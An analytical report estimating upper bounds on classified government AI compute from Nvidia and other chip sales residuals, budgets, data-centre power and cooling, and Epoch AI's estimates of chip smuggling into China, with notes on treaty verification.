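# Bounding classified AI compute from chip shipments, defense budgets and site power

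## What counts as classified AI compute, and what an upper bound can say

Classified AI compute is the stock of AI accelerators that do classified government work. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs. Governments use these chips for purposes including nuclear weapons research and intelligence, and do not publish how many they use.

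An outsider can still work out the maximum number of chips in classified use. Every chip has a seller and a buyer, and the chips draw a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. Sales figures, budget totals, grid connections and cooling equipment can therefore each provide an upper bound, which the true number cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold.

A chip counts as classified AI compute if it does classified work, regardless of who owns it or whether the site is publicly known. US law defines a related category, the "national security system," in much the same way. Under the statutory definition that NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces, a computer qualifies, regardless of who owns it, if an agency uses or operates it, or a contractor runs it on the agency's behalf, for purposes such as intelligence activities or the command of military forces.

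### Secret sites, secret work and company hardware

Most people probably picture classified AI compute as a government-owned machine in an unannounced building. There is no good public example of such a machine because they are secret, which is why analysts estimate bounds instead of counting.

Some classified AI work runs on computers whose location and hardware are public. One is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which ranked 19th in the world for speed in August 2025. It spent its first year on open science, then moved to a classified network, as the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025) announced. It now runs OpenAI's models for the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which NNSA oversees. Los Alamos expects a newer machine, Mission, to start in 2027 and run only classified work.

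Another category is hardware that a company owns and sets apart for secret work. In June 2026 the NNSA opened a cloud for secret nuclear weapons data with Amazon Web Services, but did not say how many chips it uses (NNSA, 2026). On the same day, Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* that Amazon was also starting a secret cloud for contractors. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave, a young company that mainly rents out AI chips, will run its AI cloud for US intelligence and defense inside data centers with SCIF accreditation. A site needs this accreditation to handle the most sensitive intelligence.

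Some supercomputers that do classified work don't count as classified AI compute. Lynx, a cluster at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, will do some classified work and possibly some other work, a laboratory strategist said in Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026). But MeriTalk reported that its 952 nodes use Intel Xeon processors, which are general-purpose chips, so on that description Lynx adds nothing to the total. If it did hold AI accelerators, its mixed use would make it unclear what share to count, and the safe choice for an upper bound would be to count all of them.

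### Ownership, location and use

An analyst often can't infer whose work a chip does from who owns it or where it is. In 2021 the National Security Agency signed a ten-year, $2 billion contract for high-performance computing as a service. According to HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise wins $2B GreenLake contract with the National Security Agency* (2021), HPE manages the system, a data-center company named QTS hosts it, and the agency uses it. An analyst who searched for buildings belonging to the NSA would miss it. A machine's use can also change over time. When Venado switched to classified work, its owner and site stayed the same, and there was no reason for any sales record to change.

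The best public data on who owns AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research organization. The data doesn't include the chips' location, and its "China" category means companies based in mainland China, which doesn't imply state ownership. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not to the customer. OpenAI therefore barely appears in the ownership data, because it owns almost none of the hardware it runs on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which covers users, puts OpenAI at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An intelligence agency that rents chips would be just as hard to find in the ownership data.

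A grid connection or satellite image shows where a site is, but not whose work is done there. Contracts and security accreditations are the only records that bear directly on use, but they rarely include the number of chips. A budget measures spending, which is close to use, but it combines rent with purchases.

### Adding up unlike chips

AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count is nearly useless. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For any type of chip,

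H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of one H100)

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. 8-bit is a compact number format that the large AI laboratories now use widely. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100e, and Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53. A hundred thousand chips of unknown type could therefore be 66,000 H100e if they are Trainium2s, or 253,000 if they are GB200s.

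These figures come from specification sheets and leave out a good deal, including memory and networking. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists that memory as over 40 percent faster, yet the H200 counts as 1.00 H100e because its peak arithmetic is about the same. Networking matters because ten thousand chips joined by fast links can train one large model far more easily than the same chips scattered over a hundred offices. At least one draft treaty addresses both problems. It sets the largest unregistered cluster at 16 H100e, and Parshall (2026) notes in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that it also caps total memory at 1,280 gigabytes and treats chips joined by fast enough links as one cluster. The memory cap allows exactly 16 H100s but only 9 H200s.

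Another factor is utilization, the share of its peak performance that a chip reaches in practice. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) tested AMD's MI300X against Nvidia's chips for five months and concluded in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* that the MI300X's specifications on paper did not represent its real performance. Even good chips fall well short of their peak. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would keep about 20,000 H100s busy for two years. At the full 8-bit rate they would finish in about 290 days, so the estimate corresponds to 40 percent of the H100e peak, though part of that gap comes from the choice of number format.

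H100e is still a reasonable unit for bounding hardware. But an upper bound in H100e is a bound on capacity, and we can infer little from it about how anyone used that capacity.

### From money to heat

The records can check one another because money buys chips, chips need power, and power becomes heat.

Dividing a sum of money by the price per chip gives the number of chips it could buy. Epoch AI uses the same method to estimate Nvidia's shipments from its revenue. One figure it checks against comes from Nvidia's chief executive, who said that 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had brought in $100 billion. That is $25,000 per chip, and at that price $1 billion buys 40,000 chips.

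Getting from chips to power takes more care. An H100 has a rating of 700 watts, but it sits in a server with processors, memory and fans. Parshall works from an eight-chip server rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 per chip, and takes 80 percent of that as a realistic load, so about 1 kilowatt. This is IT power: the electricity that servers and network equipment use, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, covers the rest:

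PUE = total facility power ÷ IT power

A PUE of 1.2 means that every kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 for cooling, fans, pumps and losses. In 2026 the average was 1.52 across the facilities in a global survey, but 1.36 with large facilities weighted by size, and new large sites often reach 1.3 or lower, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). Parshall assumes the equivalent of 1.6 for a small hidden cluster with ordinary air conditioning. The ratio is less clear when a computer room shares a building with offices, as a secret one might well do. ISO/IEC's *Power usage effectiveness (PUE)* (2026), the latest edition of the international standard, added a separate variant for that case.

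Confusing IT power with total power can make an estimate badly wrong. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for the end of 2025 without saying which it meant. Epoch AI thinks IT power is much more likely, and assuming IT power gives the 1.74 million H100e above. If OpenAI meant total power, the estimate could fall to a little over a million.

Nearly all the power a chip draws becomes heat that has to be removed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Such a facility typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of that size.

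OpenAI is a rare case where the chain can be tested, because both its power and its spending are available. Starting from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill, Epoch AI estimates 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, within 6 percent of the power-based figure. The match is much worse for the end of 2024, when the two methods give 506,000 and 384,000. Errors of a third are therefore possible even for a company that discloses its power.

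### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

An upper bound is a value that the true amount cannot exceed if its assumptions hold. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI is instead a best estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The top of that interval is not an upper bound, because Epoch AI's model leaves a 5% chance that the true amount is higher.

A lower bound usually comes from documented cases. After Venado moved to its classified network, for example, the United States had at least 2,560 AI chips on classified work. An upper bound built from sales records can be far higher. A large gap doesn't make the upper bound wrong, but "at most 500,000" does not mean "about 500,000".

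To get a reliable upper bound, an analyst has to choose assumptions that give more chips at every step, which means using the lowest credible price and wattage per H100e and the lowest credible PUE. A site with 130 megawatts of total power has 100 megawatts of IT power at a PUE of 1.3 but only about 86 at the survey average of 1.52, so using the average may make the bound too low.

Several bounds on the same quantity combine very simply. If the true amount is no more than A, no more than B and no more than C, then it is no more than the smallest of the three. Take an invented country whose secret programs hold 15,000 H100e. An analyst who does not know this finds three limits:

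- Sales records leave 60,000 H100e in the country without a known owner.
- The secret budget has room for at most $1.2 billion of AI hardware, which at $30,000 per H100e is 40,000.
- The secret sites can draw at most 36 megawatts from the grid, which at 1.8 kilowatts per H100e is 20,000.

All three are true, so 20,000 is a valid ceiling, and averaging it with the others would only make it worse.

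Now suppose there is one more site, with its own gas turbines and another 10,000 H100e. The country then holds 25,000 H100e, and the ceiling of 20,000 is wrong because the analyst assumed that all the power came from the grid. The analyst has to discard that ceiling and go back to 40,000, since the sales and budget limits still hold.

The lowest bound is the least trustworthy, because a mistake that makes a bound too low also makes it more likely to be the lowest, and so the one people quote. Adding more bounds does not solve this problem. If three bounds each have a 90 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that the lowest is right is 0.9³, or about 73 percent.

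The bounds also have to apply to the same quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten start from some 20 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace all but 4.5 million to an owning company. They think much of the remainder is probably traceable too, and treat the last million or so as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster. The one million figure assumes those other chips are traceable, so it is closer to an estimate than a bound. Neither number limits classified AI compute, because a chip traced to Amazon may be in a secret cloud.

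### The analyst and the verifier

An upper bound on classified AI compute is useful to two groups. Open-source analysts have only published records, and want to know how much AI hardware a government could hold in secret and whether that amount is trivial next to the commercial stock. Verifiers are inspectorates or treaty partners with agreed rights of access to records or sites.

The verifier has a broader job, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide into checking that declared uses comply with the rules, that the known data centers are fully accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. They are concerned with thousands of chips running for months. Parshall calls the search for undeclared chips "completeness" and checking what the declared ones are doing "correctness". Upper bounds help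 with completeness. The analyst's question is slightly different because it covers classified compute, including systems nobody is hiding, such as Venado, but not a company's undeclared cluster.

A verifier most wants to rule out that a state secretly holds enough hardware for a frontier-scale training run. Parshall's 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, including cooling, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts. But Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state that already has the chips could probably hide them in separate clusters of 5,000. Four such clusters would hold all 20,000 chips, and each would draw about 8 megawatts, which is below the satellite threshold. Acquiring the chips is harder to conceal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature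 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) expect that even classified programs bought their chips through channels that are traceable at some point in the supply chain.

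## Chip sales: subtracting the known owners

If secret programs buy their chips from the same companies as everyone else, sales records limit how many chips those programs can own. An analyst estimates how many chips the designers have sold and subtracts the ones that belong to known owners. What remains is the residual:

residual = chips sold − chips traced to identified owners

Epoch AI publishes datasets on chip sales and chip owners. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Subtracting the known owners' holdings from Nvidia's sales leaves about 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2025. Private companies probably own most of that, but nobody has published a full breakdown.

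### From revenue to chips

Nvidia rarely says how many chips it has sold, but it reports its revenue from them every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales dataset estimates the number sold, starting from that revenue.

The relevant line in Nvidia's accounts is compute revenue, which excludes the cables and switches that connect chips. It was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year, $102.3 billion the year after, and another $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI subtracts 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services and treats the rest as hardware.

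The next step is to split each quarter's revenue by chip model. Nvidia doesn't publish a consistent breakdown, but its executives disclose a good deal on earnings calls. They said, for example, that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. The next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70 percent of compute revenue.

Dividing by price then gives the number of chips. Nvidia seems not to have published a list price for a flagship AI product since 2020, so the prices come from press reports and analysts, and the model uses a range for each chip:

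| Chip | Price per chip | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2022–2023) | $10,000–15,000 | 0.32 |
| H100 and H200 (2023) | $27,000–35,000 | 1.00 |
| H100 and H200 (2025) | $22,000–30,000 | 1.00 |
| H20, made for China (2024) | $10,000–15,000 | 0.15 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | $33,000–42,000 | 2.53 |

For example, at about $37,000 per GPU, the middle of the range, the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue paid for roughly 300,000 GPUs, or 750,000 H100e. Two of that fiscal quarter's three months fell in 2024, so about 200,000 of the GPUs should belong to the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table lists 201,000.

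Nvidia sells some of its chips inside servers, so part of its data-center revenue comes from parts other than GPUs, such as processors, memory and metal. A 2023 estimate put these servers at about 20 percent of that revenue and the non-GPU parts at less than 10 percent. Epoch AI widens its price ranges instead of modeling this separately.

The analysts can also check their model against Nvidia's own figures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, not counting China. (Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately.) The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its combined count is within 3 percent of Nvidia's, but its Blackwell figure is about 15 percent too low.

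That miss is larger in H100 equivalents (H100e), because each Blackwell counts as two and a half H100s. The 460,000 Blackwells missing from the model would equal almost 1.2 million H100e, while the extra Hoppers in it would equal 300,000. If Nvidia's figures are exact, the model was short by nearly 900,000 H100e. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or underestimated how many of the cheaper Blackwell versions Nvidia sold.

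Huang's Hopper figures don't quite fit together either. He gave 4 million chips and $100 billion, which works out to the $25,000 price used earlier, but the revenue split assigns about $126 billion to Hopper. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million, so the average price was probably closer to $30,000. The lower price is still the safe one for an upper bound.

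### Google, Amazon and AMD

Google designs its own TPUs, and until 2026 it didn't sell them. It buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles their physical design and arranges their manufacture. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in AI revenue for its 2024 fiscal year, 65 to 70 percent of it from custom chips. Meta was the other main customer and spent about $1 billion, a figure that became public because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Google's share was therefore roughly $7 to 7.5 billion.

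Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU by adding up its manufacturing costs and applying Broadcom's profit margin, which Epoch puts at about 60 percent. A TPUv7 costs around $5,000 to make, so Google pays about $12,000. Epoch has to guess the costs, margins and mix of models, and Google has published nothing about most of these.

The estimates for Amazon depend mainly on one statement from February 2026, when the company said it had "landed" 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips. It didn't say whether that meant delivered or running. AMD, by contrast, sells its AI chips to outsiders but reports their revenue together with that of ordinary server processors. It has said that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and the model starts from that figure.

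Most of the 90% intervals in the sales dataset span about a factor of two, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's tend to be narrower. The interval for H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 is 676,000 to 930,000 chips, while the interval for Google's TPUv5e in the same quarter is 216,000 to 535,000.

Even a wide interval can miss the true value. In a note in the January 2026 table, Epoch AI was relatively confident that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2s. About a week later, Amazon reported 1.4 million. *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch AI then lowered its central estimate from 2.5 million. An earlier update had raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36 percent after experts commented on which models Google was buying.

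Neither change affects the residual. Epoch AI assigns every Trainium to Amazon and every TPU sold before 2026 to Google, so an error in the number sold changes total sales and the known owners' holdings by the same amount. Nearly all the uncertainty about secret ownership concerns Nvidia's customers.

AMD adds a little. Epoch AI thinks Meta, Microsoft and Oracle buy most of AMD's AI chips, but one model, the MI300A, went mainly to scientific machines such as those at the US national laboratories. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, has about 44,500 MI300As, 17 times the number of chips in Venado. The Nvidia residual doesn't include any of these AMD chips.

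### Who owns the chips

The designers in the dataset had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 71 percent belonged to the five hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their share was 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, mostly TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent of the total, excluding smuggled chips.

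The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's chips is lower, at around 60 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the owners dataset bases this estimate on several kinds of evidence. Nvidia periodically reports the share of its data-center revenue that comes from large cloud companies, which has stayed near 50 percent. That figure usually excludes Meta, which doesn't rent out its chips. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each company buys. The hyperscalers also report their total capital spending, which Epoch AI used to check the estimates. One estimate implied that Meta spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips in 2025, which looked wrong, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share from 11 to about 13 percent.

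It then corrects for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average customer's dollar by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50 percent and d between 5 and 10 percent, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, which adds two or three points to the hyperscalers' share. An analyst who wants a cautious upper bound could leave the correction out, because it makes the residual smaller.

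Some other owners are easier to measure. CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, young companies that rent out chips. It is publicly traded and reports how much power its data centers have, from which Epoch AI infers about 850,000 H100e. xAI, the AI company that merged with SpaceX, had about 550,000 in its two big data centers near Memphis. Official sales to China since 2022 come to about 400,000.

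In September 2026 Epoch AI put Nvidia's total at over 13 million H100e for the end of 2025. Using 13 million, the subtraction goes as follows:

| | Million H100e, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips sold since 2022 | 13.0 |
| Five hyperscalers (about 60%) | −7.8 |
| CoreWeave | −0.85 |
| xAI | −0.55 |
| Official sales to China | −0.4 |
| Residual | 3.4 |

The residual is 26 percent of the total, which matches Epoch AI's own description of the unexplained part as roughly a quarter.

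### How wrong the residual could be

A residual can have a much larger percentage error than the numbers that go into it, because it is a small difference between two big ones. The way to calculate the error depends on how the analyst arrived at the holdings. Epoch AI mostly estimates owners' shares of Nvidia's sales and multiplies them by the total. If N is the total and s is the identified share,

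residual = N × (1 − s)

Suppose that N is 13 million, plus or minus 10 percent, and that s is 74 percent, plus or minus 5 points. The errors in N and s are more or less unrelated, so they combine as

√(0.10² + (0.05 ÷ 0.26)²) ≈ 0.22

and 22 percent of 3.4 million is about 0.7 million. Most of that comes from the share. Five points sounds small, but it is almost a fifth of the 26 percent that remains.

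It is easy to get this wrong by taking the total and the identified holdings from two tables and treating their errors as independent. With an error of 10 percent on 13 million and 8 percent on 9.6 million, the result is

√(1.3² + 0.77²) ≈ 1.5 million

which is twice as large. The mistake is to imagine that Nvidia could have sold 10 percent more chips without the hyperscalers owning any more of them. When the total goes up by 10 percent, their holdings go up too, and the residual rises by about 0.3 million instead of 1.3 million. Epoch AI's *FAQ* has a similar warning about comparing two companies, whose intervals can overlap even when one company almost certainly owns more chips than the other.

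The errors don't cancel completely, because the figures for CoreWeave and xAI come from their power capacity and stay the same when the Nvidia total changes. The true error is therefore a bit above 0.7 million.

The upper bound on the residual is 4.4 million H100e, based on a total of 14.3 million and an identified share of 69 percent. This is close to the 4.5 million untraced chips that Koopmanschap and Barten started from.

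Ordinary mistakes in the data can be as large as the uncertainties above. Until April 2026 the owners dataset failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which inflated the "Other" category by around 1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). This error made the ceiling on secret ownership too high, so the ceiling was still valid. Crediting Oracle with a million chips it didn't have would have made the ceiling too low, and the error bars would not have reflected the mistake.

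### Chips in warehouses, in transit and in the scrap heap

A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be running yet. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server maker, and the server may take weeks or months to reach a data center and start running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two.

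The safe assumption is that chips are installed without delay. Allowing for delays could shrink the residual by a fifth or more, but they vary too much to justify that reduction in an upper bound. CoreWeave needed about three months to install its chips in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, and a well-funded secret program might be just as quick.

Delays also distort the subtraction, because some owners' holdings are estimated from the capacity they have running. Chips that xAI has received but not switched on are counted in Nvidia's sales but not in xAI's total, so they end up in the residual. Epoch AI adjusted for this in its estimate for CoreWeave, raising it from 781,000 to 852,000 H100e to include chips waiting for power.

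The sales totals and the residual both exclude Nvidia's own inventory. At the end of 2025, that inventory was $21 billion, equal to about 30 percent of a recent quarter's sales.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract worn-out chips from its totals, but so far this makes little difference. Nvidia's 2022 sales come to only about 270,000 H100e in the January 2026 table, so removing all of them would lower the total by 2 percent. Resale could matter more. When a cloud company sells its old chips, the sale doesn't appear in Nvidia's revenue, and the chips still count as the cloud company's. A government that bought them could therefore own more than the residual allows.

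### An estimate for late 2026

The breakdown by owner ends in December 2025, so any residual for late 2026 is an extrapolation. Data from January 2026 showed that the world's stock of AI computing power had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI published a lower estimate in October 2026, finding that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

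Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If sales grew 2.5 times a year, or about 26 percent a quarter, Nvidia would have sold 3.7, 4.7 and 5.9 million in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing its total to around 27 million by the end of September. If the unexplained share stayed at 26 percent, the residual was about 7 million H100e. Applying the older growth rate of 3.3 times a year to the stock instead gives 8.3 million.

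Google's TPU shipments offer a partial check on the same growth rate. It predicts a rise from 976,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to 1.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the actual figure at 2 million. But half of that 2 million came from a sudden jump over the previous quarter, so the assumption of steady growth was wrong for most of the year. Nvidia's growth may have been uneven too, since it hadn't booked any revenue from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as of its quarter ending in July.

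There is also reason to think that the unexplained share has grown. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, and that the hyperscalers' share of data-center revenue, including Meta, fell to slightly over 50 percent. If hyperscalers took only 53 percent of the chips sold in 2026 and the other identified owners kept their old shares, the unexplained remainder would be closer to 8 million than 7 million.

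The other reason is that Google no longer owns all TPUs. Anthropic has ordered its own from Broadcom, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September 2026 that a 1-gigawatt deployment was underway. Epoch AI estimates that 1 gigawatt powers roughly 600,000 TPUv7s, which is about 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic is easy to identify as a buyer, but once Broadcom sells TPUs to companies other than Google, analysts have to trace Broadcom's customers as well as Nvidia's.

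### Which government chips the residual covers

The ceiling of 4.4 million for the end of 2025 applies to Nvidia chips that a government owns and bought through ordinary channels. It doesn't cover classified clouds such as Amazon's and CoreWeave's, because the subtraction has already removed those companies' chips. A smaller contractor's chips remain in the residual because nobody has identified their owner.

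The sales dataset leaves out chips from Intel, chips from startups such as Cerebras and Groq, and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, so the bound needs a separate allowance for them. Epoch AI thinks they probably make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, but 10 percent of 20 million H100e is still 2 million. Smuggled and Chinese-made chips cause separate problems, especially for a bound on China.

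### Who probably owns the rest

Epoch AI thinks neoclouds, of which there are dozens besides CoreWeave, may own most of the residual. This is uncertain because CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true of their chips, those 15 companies own less than 850,000 H100e, or a quarter of the residual. The rest of the neocloud share would have to be in Asia and the Middle East, or spread over many small firms.

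Another large group is what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning computing projects supported by governments outside the United States. These projects made up 15 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. The global stock of AI compute tripled that year to about 20 million H100e, and Nvidia supplied over 60 percent of the increase, or about 8 million. Sovereign AI projects may therefore have received around 1.2 million. Despite the name, companies own most of these projects, and Nvidia says the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

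Tesla has said it had 120,000 H100e for AI training in September 2025. Smuggling to China probably accounts for another 300,000 to 1.6 million, since smugglers seem to get their chips through server makers and small Asian cloud companies rather than from the hyperscalers.

Added together, these groups could hold between 2.5 and 3.8 million H100e, which would explain most or all of the 3.4 million residual. That total counts some chips twice, because a French neocloud can also be a sovereign AI project, but it also leaves out the many ordinary companies and universities that buy their own chips. It would be surprising if governments' secret purchases were more than a small part of the residual, but an analyst can't lower an upper bound by subtracting chips that only probably belong to someone else.

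Data on known machines also support this. Epoch AI found that industry's share of the computing power in its list of AI supercomputers rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. This evidence is fairly weak, because a secret supercomputer wouldn't be on the list.

The simplest solution would be for Nvidia to publish its sales to the US government. No customer group in the disclosures Epoch AI has collected covers these sales. Hyperscalers and cloud companies are commercial, and sovereign AI is by definition outside the United States. Nvidia's regulatory filings give revenue shares for its largest customers but don't name them, and these customers are generally server makers and other intermediaries.

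An agency could also make very large purchases without showing up that way. Companies often use 10 percent of revenue as the threshold for disclosing a large customer. Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so a government could have spent almost $20 billion that year and stayed below that threshold. At $37,000 per GPU, that would buy about 540,000 Blackwells, or 1.4 million H100e.

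Nvidia knows more than it publishes. It estimates who its indirect customers are from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. A treaty verifier might ask to see these records, but even they could be misleading if an agency buys through a contractor, because the order would be in the contractor's name.

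## Chips missing from the sales records

A secret buyer's chips can be missing from the sales records in two ways. The designer may count a chip as sold without outsiders knowing who ended up with it, or the chip may never be counted because no tracked company sold it. China is the best-documented example of both. US export controls have barred it from buying the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to smuggle chips and make their own, and American prosecutors and researchers a reason to look for them.

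### How a sold chip loses its owner

The largest alleged smuggling scheme involved Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which sent most of them to China through brokers. Nvidia's revenue includes those chips, so any estimate of its sales does too. But Nvidia sold the chips to Supermicro, which sold them to the front company, so neither sale would show a buyer in China.

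Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Customs records can also reveal a gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. At the price in the Supermicro case, roughly $18,000 per H100e ($2.5 billion for about 141,000), the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of those servers may not have held AI chips.

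Most smuggled chips are probably already counted in the worldwide residual, so they don't invalidate its ceiling of 4.4 million H100e. But a ceiling on Nvidia chips in China based only on official sales, 400,000 H100e, would probably be too low by a factor of more than two.

### Epoch AI's smuggling estimate

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so it made one estimate from each end.

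The first estimate is of chip diversion, and it starts with a database of allegations from indictments and investigative reporting. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 percent of that total, and the smallest case involves a college student and six chips.

Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went there. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, which leaves about 80 percent. Finally, it scales up for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

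smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

In a rough version of this estimate, the total depends heavily on the last term, the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Counting three-quarters of Supermicro's chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of the others gives about 190,000 H100e, which the discount reduces to 150,000. The total is then 600,000 if investigators detect 25 percent of smuggling (Epoch AI's median), 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent, and 190,000 if they detect 80 percent. The full model's interval for diversion is almost the same as this range of 190,000 to 1.5 million.

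The evidence for the detection rate is thin. Epoch AI drew on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about a third). It reasoned that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. Epoch AI gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote.

The second estimate covers resale and multiplies the number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for bigger vendors between April and July 2025, when the United States had banned sales of the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion in chips during those months,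 with one reseller handling almost $400 million. Epoch AI then adds a margin for chips that never pass through a dealer.

| Estimate | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only if their errors are independent. The estimates rely partly on the same news reports, and five cases appear in both sets of evidence, so a cautious analyst might prefer to use the resale figure of 2.3 million as the high end.

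Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% interval of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. Much of the difference from Epoch AI's figure arises because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

These estimates share a source, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI's resale model is based heavily on CNAS's. New evidence can also change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

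### What the range means for a secret buyer

Legal sales are much easier to estimate than smuggling. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for China's legal purchases of foreign chips is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, so the top is about 1.4 times the bottom. For Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, the ratio is 5.5.

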